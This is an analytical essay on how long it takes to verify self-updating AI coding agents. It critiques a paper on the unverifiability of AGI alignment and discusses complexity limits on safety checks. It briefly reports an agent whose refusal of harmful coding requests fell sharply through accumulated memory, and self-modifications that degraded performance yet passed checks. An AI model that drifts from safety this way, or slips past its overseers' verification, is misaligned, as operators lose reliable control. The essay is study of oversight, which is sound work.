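# Verification time as a safety constraint on AI systems that update themselves in sequence

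## What certifying a self-updating system involves

Verification time is the time from the start of a check on an AI system to its result. If developers release a system once and don't change it, verification time mainly affects expense. It becomes a safety constraint when each version of the system produces or proposes the next, because a new version can be ready to run before anyone knows whether it is safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The self-updating systems that researchers have since built around language models mostly rely on tests instead.

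*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. In each round, a second model reads logs of tasks the agent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a bug report. The agent then implements that improvement in its own Python code. One patch let its editing tool show a chosen range of lines instead of only whole files. Another made the agent discard any solution that changed only test files and try again, up to three times. Each patched agent is a new version, which may write later patches if it still compiles and can still edit code. The first version solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50%.

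The tests in this loop measure coding ability. For safety, Zhang and colleagues rely on a sandbox that isolates the agent from the host computer, a time limit on every execution, and their own monitoring of the changes. To certify each version, an operator would have to add a check that the agent satisfies some stated property, such as never deleting a file outside its working directory, whatever task it receives.

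### What an update can change

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and the scaffold. The model consists of weights, the numbers set during training. The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), the memory, the tools, and the code that controls what happens in which order. Zhang and colleagues freeze the weights, so they update only the scaffold.

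A single lineage can include more than one kind of update. In one lineage from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the first patch only changed a prompt, telling the agent to read the existing code before writing any. The next replaced the agent's single-step procedure with a two-stage one, in which the agent extracts a plan from the test files and then has to follow it. The line between code and prompt is also not very firm, since the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) can edit its entire codebase, which includes its prompts. Any of these changes is an update because the agent keeps it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts only changes that the agent retains and uses again in later work.

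An operator who checks a system thoroughly only when its weights change can miss updates that make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a coding benchmark for three rounds, summarise what had worked, and carry those summaries along as text. The share of requests it refused in a test of harmful programming tasks fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. This is one model on one test, but the weights did not change, so a certificate that covered only the weights would have remained valid despite the drop in refusals.

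### Why a sequence differs from a single release

A certificate is evidence about the version that the verifier examined. A three-line patch can remove a permission check, so the certificate for version 12 does not carry over to version 13 merely because the two look alike. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, distinguishes the safety property, which must stay fixed, from the certificate, which must be worked out again for every version. If the safety property changed along with the system, any version could pass.

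Each version also depends on the one before it, because version *n* writes version *n*+1. Zhang and colleagues normally keep an archive of all working versions and can branch from any of them. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the best score was 23% instead of 50%, which they attribute to poor modifications that made later improvement harder. This comparison appears to rest on single runs and measures ability, but there is some evidence of the same pattern for safety. Shao and colleagues studied models that train themselves on tasks they generate, and found that the share of safe responses drifted downwards in tests run every ten steps over 200 steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools, in which an agent writes a flawed tool, stores it in its library and later reuses it in more sensitive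 settings.

If each update has a probability *p* of being bad and passing the check anyway, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* updates is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, which might be tolerable for a single release, the probability over 80 updates is about 55%. To keep it near 8%, the operator needs *p* at 0.1%. Independence is a simplification, since the same verifier is likely to miss the same kinds of error every time, but without it the total can still be as high as *n* times *p*. Statistical methods of checking have to address how to divide a fixed error budget over a long run of updates.

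A self-updating system can get worse even when every update passes a check that makes no errors about what it measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which a system is tested on 20 tasks with a timeout. The first version solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was slow but correct. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the system can solve without a time limit has fallen from 20 to 10. Every approval was correct by the test's standard. The example is artificial, and a longer timeout would immediately reveal the decline, but the decline requires neither an adversary nor a malfunction.

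### Verdicts, waiting and rates

A verifier is the procedure that checks whether a version has the required property. It is sound if it never approves a version that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every version that has it. Moser and colleagues define both terms for the property "is better than its predecessor", but the same definitions work for "is safe". Each is trivial to achieve alone because, as they point out, a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, but a sound verifier that rejects nearly every good version will not stay in use for long.

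Operation is stalled if a new version does not run until the verifier has approved it, and unstalled if it starts while the verdict is pending. Zhang and colleagues have to run each new version of their coding agent to test it, but they do not use it outside the test, including to write further patches, until it is approved. In that sense their loop is stalled, and a sandbox contains the new version during testing.

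How much waiting slows a self-updating system depends on latency, the wait for one verdict, and throughput, the number of verdicts per day. The 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, with two rounds running side by side. Throughput was therefore nearly six versions a day. If two rounds were always running, each version took a little over eight hours from the start of its patch to the end of its tests.

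Adding machines easily raises throughput, but it reduces latency only if parts of the check can run at the same time. That is possible for a benchmark of separate tasks, but not for a month of observing one system in use. Latency limits how fast a sequence of updates can proceed. If each check takes a little over eight hours and version *n*+1 must be approved before it can write version *n*+2, a single lineage advances by fewer than three versions a day, however many machines are available. The archive avoids this limit by growing several branches at once, which works for a search but is little help to an operator with one deployed system to update.

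### How long a check can take

Eight hours is an average, and the time varies between versions. Zhang and colleagues give each new version 10 tasks first, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and a further 140 only if it does well. A broken version therefore takes a small fraction of the time to check that a promising one does. The worst-case time is the longest verification time over all versions of a given size, and it can be much longer than the usual time. For example, package managers, the programs that choose mutually compatible versions of software libraries, normally finish in seconds, but for some sets of requirements every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of libraries. The operator can learn only the usual time from measurements of past runs.

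Complexity theory sorts problems by how their worst-case cost grows with the size of the input. Three classes matter for what follows:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's size. An example is whether any chain of imports leads from the agent's main file to a networking library.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence is slow. The package manager's problem is one: a proposed set of versions is easy to check.
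- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether a program with a fixed number of memory bits can ever reach a forbidden state. A hundred bits already allow about 10<sup>30</sup> configurations.

Gumbau Mezquita uses chess on boards of any size as an example of a PSPACE problem, but this is correct only if the rules also limit the number of moves. Without a limit, the problem is harder. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that the hardest problems in PSPACE take more than polynomial time depends on that assumption.

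All of these problems are at least decidable, meaning that each has a procedure that always finishes with the right answer. It is trivial to decide, for example, whether the agent's code has fewer than 10,000 lines. An undecidable problem has no such procedure, however much time is allowed. One example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly everything an operator would want to know about a program. It applies to any property that depends only on a program's outputs for given inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always correctly decide, in finite time, whether it has such a property. One example is "never outputs a command that deletes a file outside the working directory". The theorem does not cover a program's line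 count, because that is a property of its text and not its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita also notes this limit.

The theorem rules out only a verifier that handles every program, always finishes, and is both sound and complete. It still allows a proof that one particular version of the coding agent is safe, or a verifier that always finishes and never approves a bad version but rejects some good ones. The theorem also concerns idealised programs with unlimited memory. For a fixed machine with finite memory, exhaustive search would in principle settle whether a program is safe, but it would need roughly the amount of computation that the PSPACE example suggests.

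### The operator's three options

If a new version of the agent is ready before its verification is finished, the operator can wait. The old version can usually keep running in the meantime, so waiting delays the improvement without interrupting service. But if the update fixes a dangerous fault, that fault stays in use until the check ends.

The operator can also run the new version while it is still being checked. This opens an uncertified window, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as a formal result. During that window, users are exposed to a doubtful version, and a self-updating system also builds further versions on it. If a check takes eight hours and the agent patches itself every hour, about eight more versions will have descended from the unchecked one by the time the check finishes, and a rejection puts all of them in doubt.

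The operator can also check less, by running fewer tests, verifying a narrower property, or accepting a lower standard of evidence. Ren and colleagues greatly reduced checking in a coding agent called ELITE, which accepts a new version after confirming that the code compiles, that its parts load, and that short trial runs of its tools and main routine work. ELITE does not test a version on benchmark tasks before accepting it. In their comparison, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43.15 hours and a run of ELITE took 4.90. They also report 0.58 self-modification attempts per hour for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16.35 for ELITE, but these figures overstate how much faster ELITE produces successive versions, because it makes several trial patches for each one. In the run they analysed in detail, ten generations produced five accepted updates, or about one an hour at the average running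 time.

Two of those five updates lowered the agent's score but passed the checks, which were not designed to detect such drops. A version that deletes the wrong files would probably pass too. But removing the checks lowered the average score over three benchmarks from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the 62.7% of the agent that Ren and colleagues had started with.

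## The pointwise verifier and the time a version runs unchecked

Gumbau Mezquita uses a mathematical model of the uncertified window to conclude that (1) a system that does not wait for verification always has such a window, (2) no algorithm can determine beforehand whether the new version will be unsafe during it, and (3) only systems that have stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate. The first conclusion is true almost by definition. The other two are false as stated, though a narrower version of the second is true.

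The paper is a single-author preprint, and the author credits Google's Gemini model with helping to formalize the argument mathematically. The proofs are short enough to check by hand.

### Programs, updates and traces

Every program is a string of text, so each one can be given a number. Gumbau Mezquita writes M<sub>x</sub> for the program with number *x*, and φ<sub>x</sub> for the function it computes, which is the full table of its outputs for each input. If the program never finishes on some input, the table has a gap there. The safety property *P* is a set of these functions, and a version is safe if its function belongs to the set. Two versions with identical outputs are therefore both safe or both unsafe, even if their code differs.

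The transition operator Φ represents the update by taking the number of the current version and returning the number of the next, so x<sub>t+1</sub> = Φ(x<sub>t</sub>). Applying Φ repeatedly from a starting version x<sub>0</sub> generates an evolution trace x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on. Φ has to be computable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and produces the next version from the current one. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Φ would cover everything from reading the logs of failed tasks to writing the patch.

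The formal model fits real agents only loosely. A language model samples its output at random, so the same agent can write different patches on different runs, but Φ always returns the same successor. The verdict also has no effect on the trace, so version 13 follows version 12 even if the verifier rejected version 12, which a real operator would discard. Neither simplification matters much for questions of time, because a finished patch is fixed text that a verifier can examine, however it was produced.

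Definition 7 introduces the pointwise verifier *V*, which evaluates the version at one moment only. Definition 9 pairs *V* with a function τ of program size that bounds the number of steps *V* needs to certify a program. Definition 10 covers unstalled operation and counts a version as running once it produces outputs.

### Three strengths of verifier

Whether a pointwise verifier exists depends on how many versions one procedure has to get right.

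A verifier that only has to be right about a single version at a single moment always exists, but it is worthless. A procedure that answers "safe" to everything is right about version 12 if that version is safe, and one that answers "unsafe" to everything is right if it isn't. One of the two is correct and takes almost no time, but nobody knows which. Keller (2006), in *Notes on Effective Computability*, explains to students that undecidability is about whether one procedure can handle a whole family of questions, and that it has no bearing on a single yes-or-no question.

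A more useful verifier would be right about every version in one particular trace. Whether such a verifier exists depends on the trace. If the trace ends after 80 versions, a table of 80 verdicts is enough, although someone still has to work out the verdicts. For an endless trace, the task can be trivial or impossible.

In some cases, such as this one, which is not from the paper, no verifier can be right about every version. Let "safe" mean that a program returns an output for every input, and list all programs that need no input as program 1, program 2 and so on. Version *t* returns *t* on input 0. On any other input, it first runs program *t*, and returns *t* only if that program stops. Version *t* is therefore safe exactly when program *t* stops. The update is easy to carry out, because it only has to run the current version on input 0 to get *t* and then write version *t*+1. But a verifier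 that was right about every version in this trace could decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program. For some properties, there cannot even be a weaker verifier that eventually approves every safe program, never approves an unsafe one, and may run forever on the unsafe ones. Finishing on every input is one such property, because Keller proves that no procedure can list exactly the programs that do so.

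An operator needs a verifier that works for more than one trace but need not work for all programs. Nobody knows in advance which trace the proposer will produce, so the verifier has to handle whatever the proposer is likely to write. It may also reject some good versions, which none of the three demands above allows. An operator can therefore conclude little in practice from the full-strength impossibility result, and nothing from the existence of a correct verifier for each moment.

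### The uncertified window

Proposition 2 covers an unstalled system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that for every *t* at which the verifier takes time τ(*t*) > 0, the new version runs without a verdict for at least τ(*t*) steps. This follows because the new version starts running no later than its check begins, and the check takes at least τ(*t*) steps.

Both steps have a gap. In Definition 9, τ is an upper bound on the checking time, but Proposition 2 uses it as a lower bound. A check that always finishes within ten hours may finish in two, which makes the window two hours long. The proof also relies on the version starting before the check begins, but Definition 10 only requires it to start before the check ends. If a four-hour check has been running for three hours when the version goes live, the window lasts one hour.

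The proposition is easy to correct. Let *s* be the time at which the new version starts running and *v* the time at which the verifier gives its verdict. The window lasts *v* − *s*, which is positive for every unstalled system because "unstalled" means that the new version starts before the verdict. The corrected proposition therefore restates the definition. It also doesn't need Theorem 6, the worst-case complexity result that the paper cites to guarantee that τ is above zero, because any computation takes at least one step. Nor can an operator use a worst-case theorem to determine how long the window will be for a particular update.

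The system does not have to be unstalled, though the proposition leaves this open. The new version is a finished program before anyone runs it, so the verifier can examine it first, and then it never runs unchecked. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and names stalling as the only remedy for this kind of risk, though it sacrifices availability and any fixed limit on the delay. Availability is lost only because the paper has the whole system halt after each change instead of keeping the old version in service.

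### How much running time is uncertified

The size of the window depends on how often new versions appear and how long each check takes. The figures that follow are invented, and the arithmetic is not in the paper.

Suppose an agent in use produces a new version every 6 hours and each check takes 4 hours. If each version goes into use immediately and its check starts at the same time, it runs uncertified for 4 of its 6 hours, or two thirds of the time. If the operator instead waits for the check before putting a version into use, and the version starts writing its successor only after approval, no version runs uncertified, but each cycle takes 10 hours. A hundred versions then take 1,000 hours (about six weeks) instead of 600 (25 days). In general, if the interval between versions is *r* and the checking time *c* is shorter than *r*, the uncertified share without waiting is *c*/*r*, and waiting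 lengthens the cycle to *r* + *c*.

The operator could avoid some of that delay by letting the new version write its successor in a sandbox while the verifier is still checking the new version, and keeping the new version from users until it passes. Approved versions would then arrive every 6 hours again, each one 4 hours after it was ready. Strictly, this is still unstalled operation under Definition 10, because the new version is already producing outputs. The arrangement is only as safe as the sandbox, and a rejection wastes whatever the rejected version has written in the meantime.

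If the check takes 9 hours and a new version still goes into use every 6, each version is replaced at least 3 hours before its verdict arrives, so all running time is uncertified. A single verifier also falls behind. By hour 600, after 100 releases, it has finished 66 checks. If it checks the versions in order, each one waits 3 hours longer for its verdict than the one before. The verdict on version 50 arrives 156 hours after its release, when 25 later versions have already been released and replaced. If the verifier always checks the newest version instead, every verdict arrives within 12 hours of release, but a third of the versions never get one.

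A second verifier clears the backlog, since two working side by side can start a new 9-hour check every 4.5 hours on average. But however many verifiers the operator adds, each version still runs unchecked the whole time it is in use, because its verdict arrives 3 hours after it has gone out of use. To get any certified running time, the operator has to shorten the individual check, release less often than every 9 hours, or wait for the verdict and accept a 15-hour cycle.

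An uncertified version may still be safe. If one version in 50 is unsafe and the operator returns to the previous version after a rejection, then with a 4-hour check an unsafe version is in use for about 4 hours in every 300, or 1.3% of the time. With 9-hour checks and two verifiers, the unsafe version runs for its full 6 hours and its successor, which may have inherited the fault, runs for another 3, which together make up 3% of the time. With one verifier checking versions in order, a fault that starts in version 50 and passes to its successors stays in use for 156 hours.

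These percentages measure harm fairly only if harm builds up over time. An agent that deletes a customer's database in its first minute does the same damage whether the window lasts one hour or nine. The harm from faults like that depends on whether there is a window at all.

### Forecasting the next version

An operator could safely run new versions immediately if there were a way to tell from the current version that the next one would be safe. Theorem 7 is meant to show that no such way exists.

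The theorem puts two conditions on the update. It must depend only on what the current version does, so that two versions with the same outputs get successors with the same outputs. It must also be disruptive, which in effect means that it preserves *P* for some programs and destroys it for others. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether such an update preserves *P*. Gumbau Mezquita derives this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "the update preserves this program's safety" instead of "this program is safe".

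Written out, the argument is a trick with one composite program:

1. Let G be a safe program that the update makes unsafe.
2. Take any program M, and ask whether M ever stops.
3. Build a program B that first runs M and, if M stops, behaves exactly like G.
4. If M stops, B has the same outputs as G, so the update makes B unsafe.
5. If M never stops, B never returns anything. Suppose that a program which never returns anything counts as unsafe, and that the update leaves it unsafe. The paper counts a step from unsafe to unsafe as preserved, so the update preserves B's status.

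Anyone who could forecast preservation for every program could therefore tell whether M stops, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but step 5 makes the theorem weaker than it looks. When M never stops, B is unsafe both before and after the update, so an operator who has a certificate for the current version would never be using that B. All of the difficulty may come from judging the current version, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the next version is hard to forecast.

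The paper's own example of a disruptive update has this problem. "Safe" again means returning an output for every input, and the update turns every safe program into an unsafe one. The correct forecast for the next version is therefore always "unsafe", which requires no computation. Theorem 7 still applies, because deciding whether the update *preserved* the status requires knowing whether the current version was safe.

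The theorem gives a stronger result for prohibitions, such as the rule against deleting files outside the working directory. A program that never returns anything obeys this rule, so B is now safe whether or not M stops. If the update leaves idle programs safe and makes G unsafe, then forecasting whether the next version is safe is as hard as the halting problem, even for an operator who has already certified the current one. Many of the rules an operator would want to enforce are prohibitions, so this limit on forecasting matters in practice.

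This limit applies to an idealised update, though. A patch to a real coding agent depends on how the code is written as well as what it does, so two agents with identical behaviour can receive different patches. Theorem 7's first condition then fails, so Rice's theorem no longer applies directly. The forecast may still be hard, but showing that would need a separate proof.

### Why waiting undercuts Corollary 6

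Corollary 6 combines the window with Theorem 7. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that when an unstalled system has a disruptive update, no algorithm could determine before the window whether the new version would violate *P* during it, even with complete knowledge of the current version.

But Φ is computable, so an algorithm can compute the next version from the current one alone and then run *V* on it. By Definition 9, *V* finishes within a bounded number of steps, so waiting for it to finish before the window opens gives the same verdict that would otherwise arrive at the window's end. If that verdict is correct, the algorithm has determined before the window something that, according to Corollary 6, cannot be determined then. If the verdict is wrong, it is no use at the end of the window either.

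Corollary 6 treats Theorem 7, a result about all programs, as if it applied to one. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but the corollary is about the particular version that is running. For any single case, as with version 12 above, some trivial procedure always gives the right answer. Nobody has reason to trust such a procedure until a sound verifier's verdict provides one.

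The paper also makes different assumptions about memory in the two halves of its argument. It holds that an operator can check a single version by exhaustive search, which presupposes finite memory. With finite memory, the operator can also forecast the next version's behaviour by computing that version and searching through what it does. Theorem 7, like Rice's theorem, requires unlimited memory. The contrast between a version that an operator can check and a successor that nobody can predict therefore comes partly from treating the first as finite and the second as infinite. Both searches may take absurdly long on a finite machine, but that is an objection about computing time rather than about whether prediction is possible in principle.

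The phrase "during that window" in Corollary 6 involves a smaller mistake, because it conflates violating *P* with doing harm. Both are also different from lacking a certificate. *P* concerns a version's behaviour on all inputs, so a version that deletes the wrong files only when a task mentions a certain folder violates *P* from the start. If no such task arrives in the four hours before the verdict, the version does no harm in that time.

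What is left of the corollary is still useful to an operator. No method that works for every program can replace checking the next version with studying the current one. In general, the operator has to produce the new version and examine it, however long that takes.

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Theorem 7 to the question of who verifies the verifier. Theorem 8 concerns a tower of supervisors, each overseeing the one below. To represent everything the system below might do, a supervisor must be able to run any program. Gumbau Mezquita infers that it must also be self-modifying, so its own continued correctness is undecidable, as is that of the supervisor above it. But a system can run any program without modifying itself. A Python interpreter can run any Python program while its own code stays the same. An operator can freeze the verifier while the system changes, and then needs to ask whether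 the verifier is correct only once instead of after every update. The harder problem is that a frozen verifier may become less reliable once the system has changed a lot from what it was when the verifier was written.

### Certificates that last

Corollary 4 is the paper's most sweeping claim about change. Under this corollary, only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can receive lasting certification, or in the words of the conclusion, "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

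A small counterexample, which does not come from the paper, shows that this is false. Let "safe" mean, as before, that a program returns an output for every input, where inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Write *f* for the function the current version computes. The update works as follows:

- If *f*(0) is anything other than 0, the next version computes *f* + 1. For every input, it returns the old output plus one.
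- If *f*(0) = 0, the next version never returns anything.
- If the current version never finishes on input 0, the next version never returns anything either.

The last rule keeps the update computable. The new program begins by running the old one on input 0. If the old one never finishes, the new one never gets past this step, so nobody has to find out in advance whether the old one will finish.

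This update meets both conditions of Theorem 7. The successor depends only on the current version's outputs. The update is also disruptive, because the program that always returns 0 is safe but has an unsafe successor, while a program that never returns anything is unsafe and stays unsafe. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether this update preserves safety.

Now suppose the first version computes *n* + 1. The next version computes *n* + 2, the one after that *n* + 3, and so on, by induction. If version *t* computes *n* + *t*, with *t* at least 1, then its output on input 0 is *t*, which is not 0, so its successor computes *n* + *t* + 1. Every version in the trace returns an output for every input, and no two versions compute the same function. So the system changes forever, and a proof of a few lines certifies all of its versions in advance.

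The argument works for any starting program, however elaborate, once somebody has shown that it returns an output for every input and that its output on input 0 is not 0. It therefore doesn't depend on the simplicity of a program that adds one to a number, which one could object has nothing to do with general intelligence. After *k* updates, the system returns its original output plus *k*, so a certificate for the starting version and one run on one input are enough to verify every later version.

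Corollary 4 fails for the same reason as Corollary 6. Even if no single procedure can certify every changing system, some changing systems may still have certificates. The corollary would follow from Rice's theorem if it said instead that no procedure can correctly decide, for every system and update, whether the system will stay safe. The paper's conclusion comes fairly close to this when it leaves open, as an empirical question, whether any particular deployed system ever falls into the gap.

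Gumbau Mezquita allows one way around Theorem 7, which is to restrict the update to a small, fixed set of permitted changes so that it is no longer disruptive. This reduces the system's capacity to improve itself. The counterexample shows that the restriction can be stricter than necessary. Its update would ruin some programs, but none of them occurs in the trace that starts from *n* + 1. It is enough to show that the system never reaches a version that the update would make unsafe.

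Computer scientists already prove properties of real programs that rewrite themselves. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) presents an extension to Picinae for proving properties of code that changes its own instructions as it runs. Picinae is a platform for analysing compiled programs in Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. The work includes a detailed proof for a toy program and a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a tool that replaces parts of a program without stopping it. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser that extracts memory-safety properties automatically. Its developers proved the analyser correct in Rocq, then called Coq, and ran it on several self-modifying programs from a set of challenges published in 2007.

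In all these cases, whoever writes the proof has access to the rule for changing the program, and the rule is simple enough to reason about. The induction above works because the update is three lines long. When a language model patches an agent, the update includes the model itself, with billions of weights and random sampling, and nobody has a comparable statement about what every patch from such a model will preserve. Until somebody does, the operator of such an agent has to check each version as it appears, and each check takes time.

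## What an unbounded worst-case checking cost does and does not imply

Gumbau Mezquita describes the cost of verification as "in the worst case unbounded". This could mean that the cost grows with the size of the system, that nobody can calculate a deadline, or that some checks never end. These are different problems for an operator, and only the first applies to a single version running on a machine with finite memory.

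### Three meanings of "unbounded"

If the worst-case checking time is unbounded only because it grows with the size of the version, every check still ends, and the operator can calculate the longest possible time from that size. Suppose the verifier has to try every combination of an agent's on/off settings. At a million combinations per second, 20 settings take about a second, 50 take 36 years, and 60 take over 36,000 years. No single deadline covers every size, but the operator can keep the checks short by limiting the number of settings.

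Every provably safe version may also have a finite proof without anyone being able to calculate how long the proof might be. For example, the record of a program's run proves that it stops, but even a short program can run for a very long time before stopping. Among Turing machines (simple idealised computers) with two symbols and four states, the longest run that ends takes 107 steps. With five states, it takes 47,176,870. No algorithm can calculate this maximum for every number of states, because we could then solve the halting problem by running each machine for the maximum number of steps and checking whether it had stopped.

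The same is true of safety proofs. Take a formal system that never proves a false statement, whose proofs a computer can check, and in which the record of a finite run counts as a proof of what happened during it. Let "safe" mean that a program, run without any input, never deletes a file outside its working directory. A standard argument shows that no computable function bounds the length of safety proofs:

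1. Suppose there were such a function *b*, so that every provably safe program of length *n* had a proof of at most *b*(*n*) symbols.
2. Only finitely many texts are that short. A computer could check them all and report whether a given program is provably safe. Call this search D.
3. Write a program B that contains a copy of its own text, which is a routine trick, and runs D on it. If D reports that B is provably safe, B deletes a file outside its directory. Otherwise B stops without deleting anything.
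4. If D finds a proof, the formal system has proved an unsafe program safe. If D finds none, B stops harmlessly, and the record of its run is a proof that B is safe, which D should have found. Neither is possible, so *b* does not exist.

A verifier that checks all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually approve every provably safe version. But the operator can never set a deadline after which, if the verifier has not found a proof, none exists.

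Finally, there may be no procedure that settles every case, as Rice's theorem shows for arbitrary programs. Some safe programs can't even be proved safe within a given formal system. For example, a program could search all proofs in the system and delete a file outside its directory if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the system is consistent, this program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove that it is. A verifier that looks for a proof within the system will search forever. A stronger system could supply the proof, but someone could then write a similar program for that system. Gumbau Mezquita infers from Gödel's work that a verifier tied to one formal system must either miss some safe versions or issue false certificates. That is right, but an operator may not mind if the verifier misses a program like this one.

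### Theorem 6 and the trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 6 is about growing cost and the lack of any procedure, not about proofs of incalculable length. It assumes an agent whose changes to its own code are complex enough to require partial fixed-point logic, a formal language for rules that a computer applies repeatedly until the result stops changing. On finite ordered structures, this language expresses exactly the properties in PSPACE.

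The theorem has two parts. First, checking the agent in one fixed, finite environment is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Second, no algorithm can decide whether the agent is safe in all finite environments. The second part relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from the two parts: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) at once.

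The result for a single environment leaves every case decidable, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also claims that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many functions, such as 2<sup>√*n*</sup>, grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. For an input of size 1,000, at a million steps per second, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would take less than an hour, whereas 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would take about 10<sup>287</sup> years. Ruling out sub-exponential procedures would require a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which is also unproven.

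The paper also assumes, without proof, that safety specifications need such a powerful language, but many do not. A weaker logic can express whether an agent ever reaches a forbidden state, and checking a statement in that logic takes polynomial time in the number of states. The difficulty is then that even a short program can have a very large number of states. Smaller memory or a more regular program might remove this difficulty, but a simpler specification would not.

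The result concerns a guarantee for all finite environments, and few operators need one that broad. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the guarantee has to be universal because the agent's changes may produce any configuration next. But an operator who checks each version in the environment where it will run only needs an answer for that environment. If the operator caps the agent's memory and storage at, say, 64 gigabytes, only finitely many configurations remain, so the question becomes decidable in principle.

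An operator can have any two of the trilemma's three properties only when the verifier covers a single environment. Exhaustive search, for instance, is then sound and complete but slow. Over all environments, no sound and complete verifier always finishes, so giving up speed does not make the other two properties possible together. The trilemma also applies only to a verifier that must handle every specification the language can express. A verifier for one simple property, such as whether the agent's main file ever imports a networking library, can easily have all three. The trilemma also assumes that the verifier works alone, and a polynomial-time verifier can do much more if it can query a powerful but untrusted prover.

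### Whether a fast answer can be a complete one

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, draws a practical rule from a worst-case result: an AI system that answers a complex question about the meaning of its own instructions too quickly cannot have verified the answer completely.

Young models the instructions as a list of ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, plus constraints on which meanings go together. The question is whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. In Young's example, "helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests, "honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations.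 If "honest" means actively correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests.

Young shows that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof translates 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The translation works, but self-reference adds nothing to the difficulty, because the statement the system verifies about itself is only that a consistent reading exists.

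The example is much easier than the general problem. Five of its eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and reading "helpful" as serving users' best interests satisfies both whatever the other two terms mean, so a complete check can take one step. The number of combinations, which Young notes is 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* terms, doesn't by itself make the problem hard. Each constraint in the example links only two terms, and a polynomial-time algorithm can handle such constraints for any number of terms. The hardness result requires constraints that link at least three terms.

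The rule itself misreads what a worst-case bound is about. If P differs from NP, every correct procedure for this problem is slow on some inputs. The bound does not identify those inputs, and it sets no minimum time for any particular one. A system could have several legitimate reasons for answering quickly:

- The input may be easy, as in Young's example.
- The system may have done the work earlier. If its written principles stay the same, it can check them once over a weekend and look up the result whenever a user asks something.
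- The system may already have a consistent reading, from a lucky guess or from someone else. Confirming it only takes one pass through the constraints.

Unless P equals NP, a system that answers quickly on inputs of every size must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer. An evaluator needs hard inputs with known answers to catch its mistakes, and cannot rely on timing a single response instead.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that includes such inputs. One test set, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as small neural networks, and its designer knew the right answers in advance. The largest formulas have 100 variables, which in Young's translation correspond to 100 ambiguous terms and about 10<sup>30</sup> possible readings. Four of the 13 competing tools answered all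 100 correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. For the half of the formulas that have no solution, the tools had to rule out every combination without trying each one. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern methods, but these answers would count as incomplete under Young's rule. Using the known answers, the organisers also counted 14 answers from SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, as incorrect.

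### Worst case and usual case in neural networks

Neural networks offer the best evidence on how far usual checking times fall below the worst case. In a common type, the ReLU network, each unit is on and passes its input through if that input is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs zero. If the on or off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but *n* units have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking such networks is NP-complete and introduced a method that could handle networks ten times larger than before. The method puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off for as long as possible (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021), though its worst case is still exponential.

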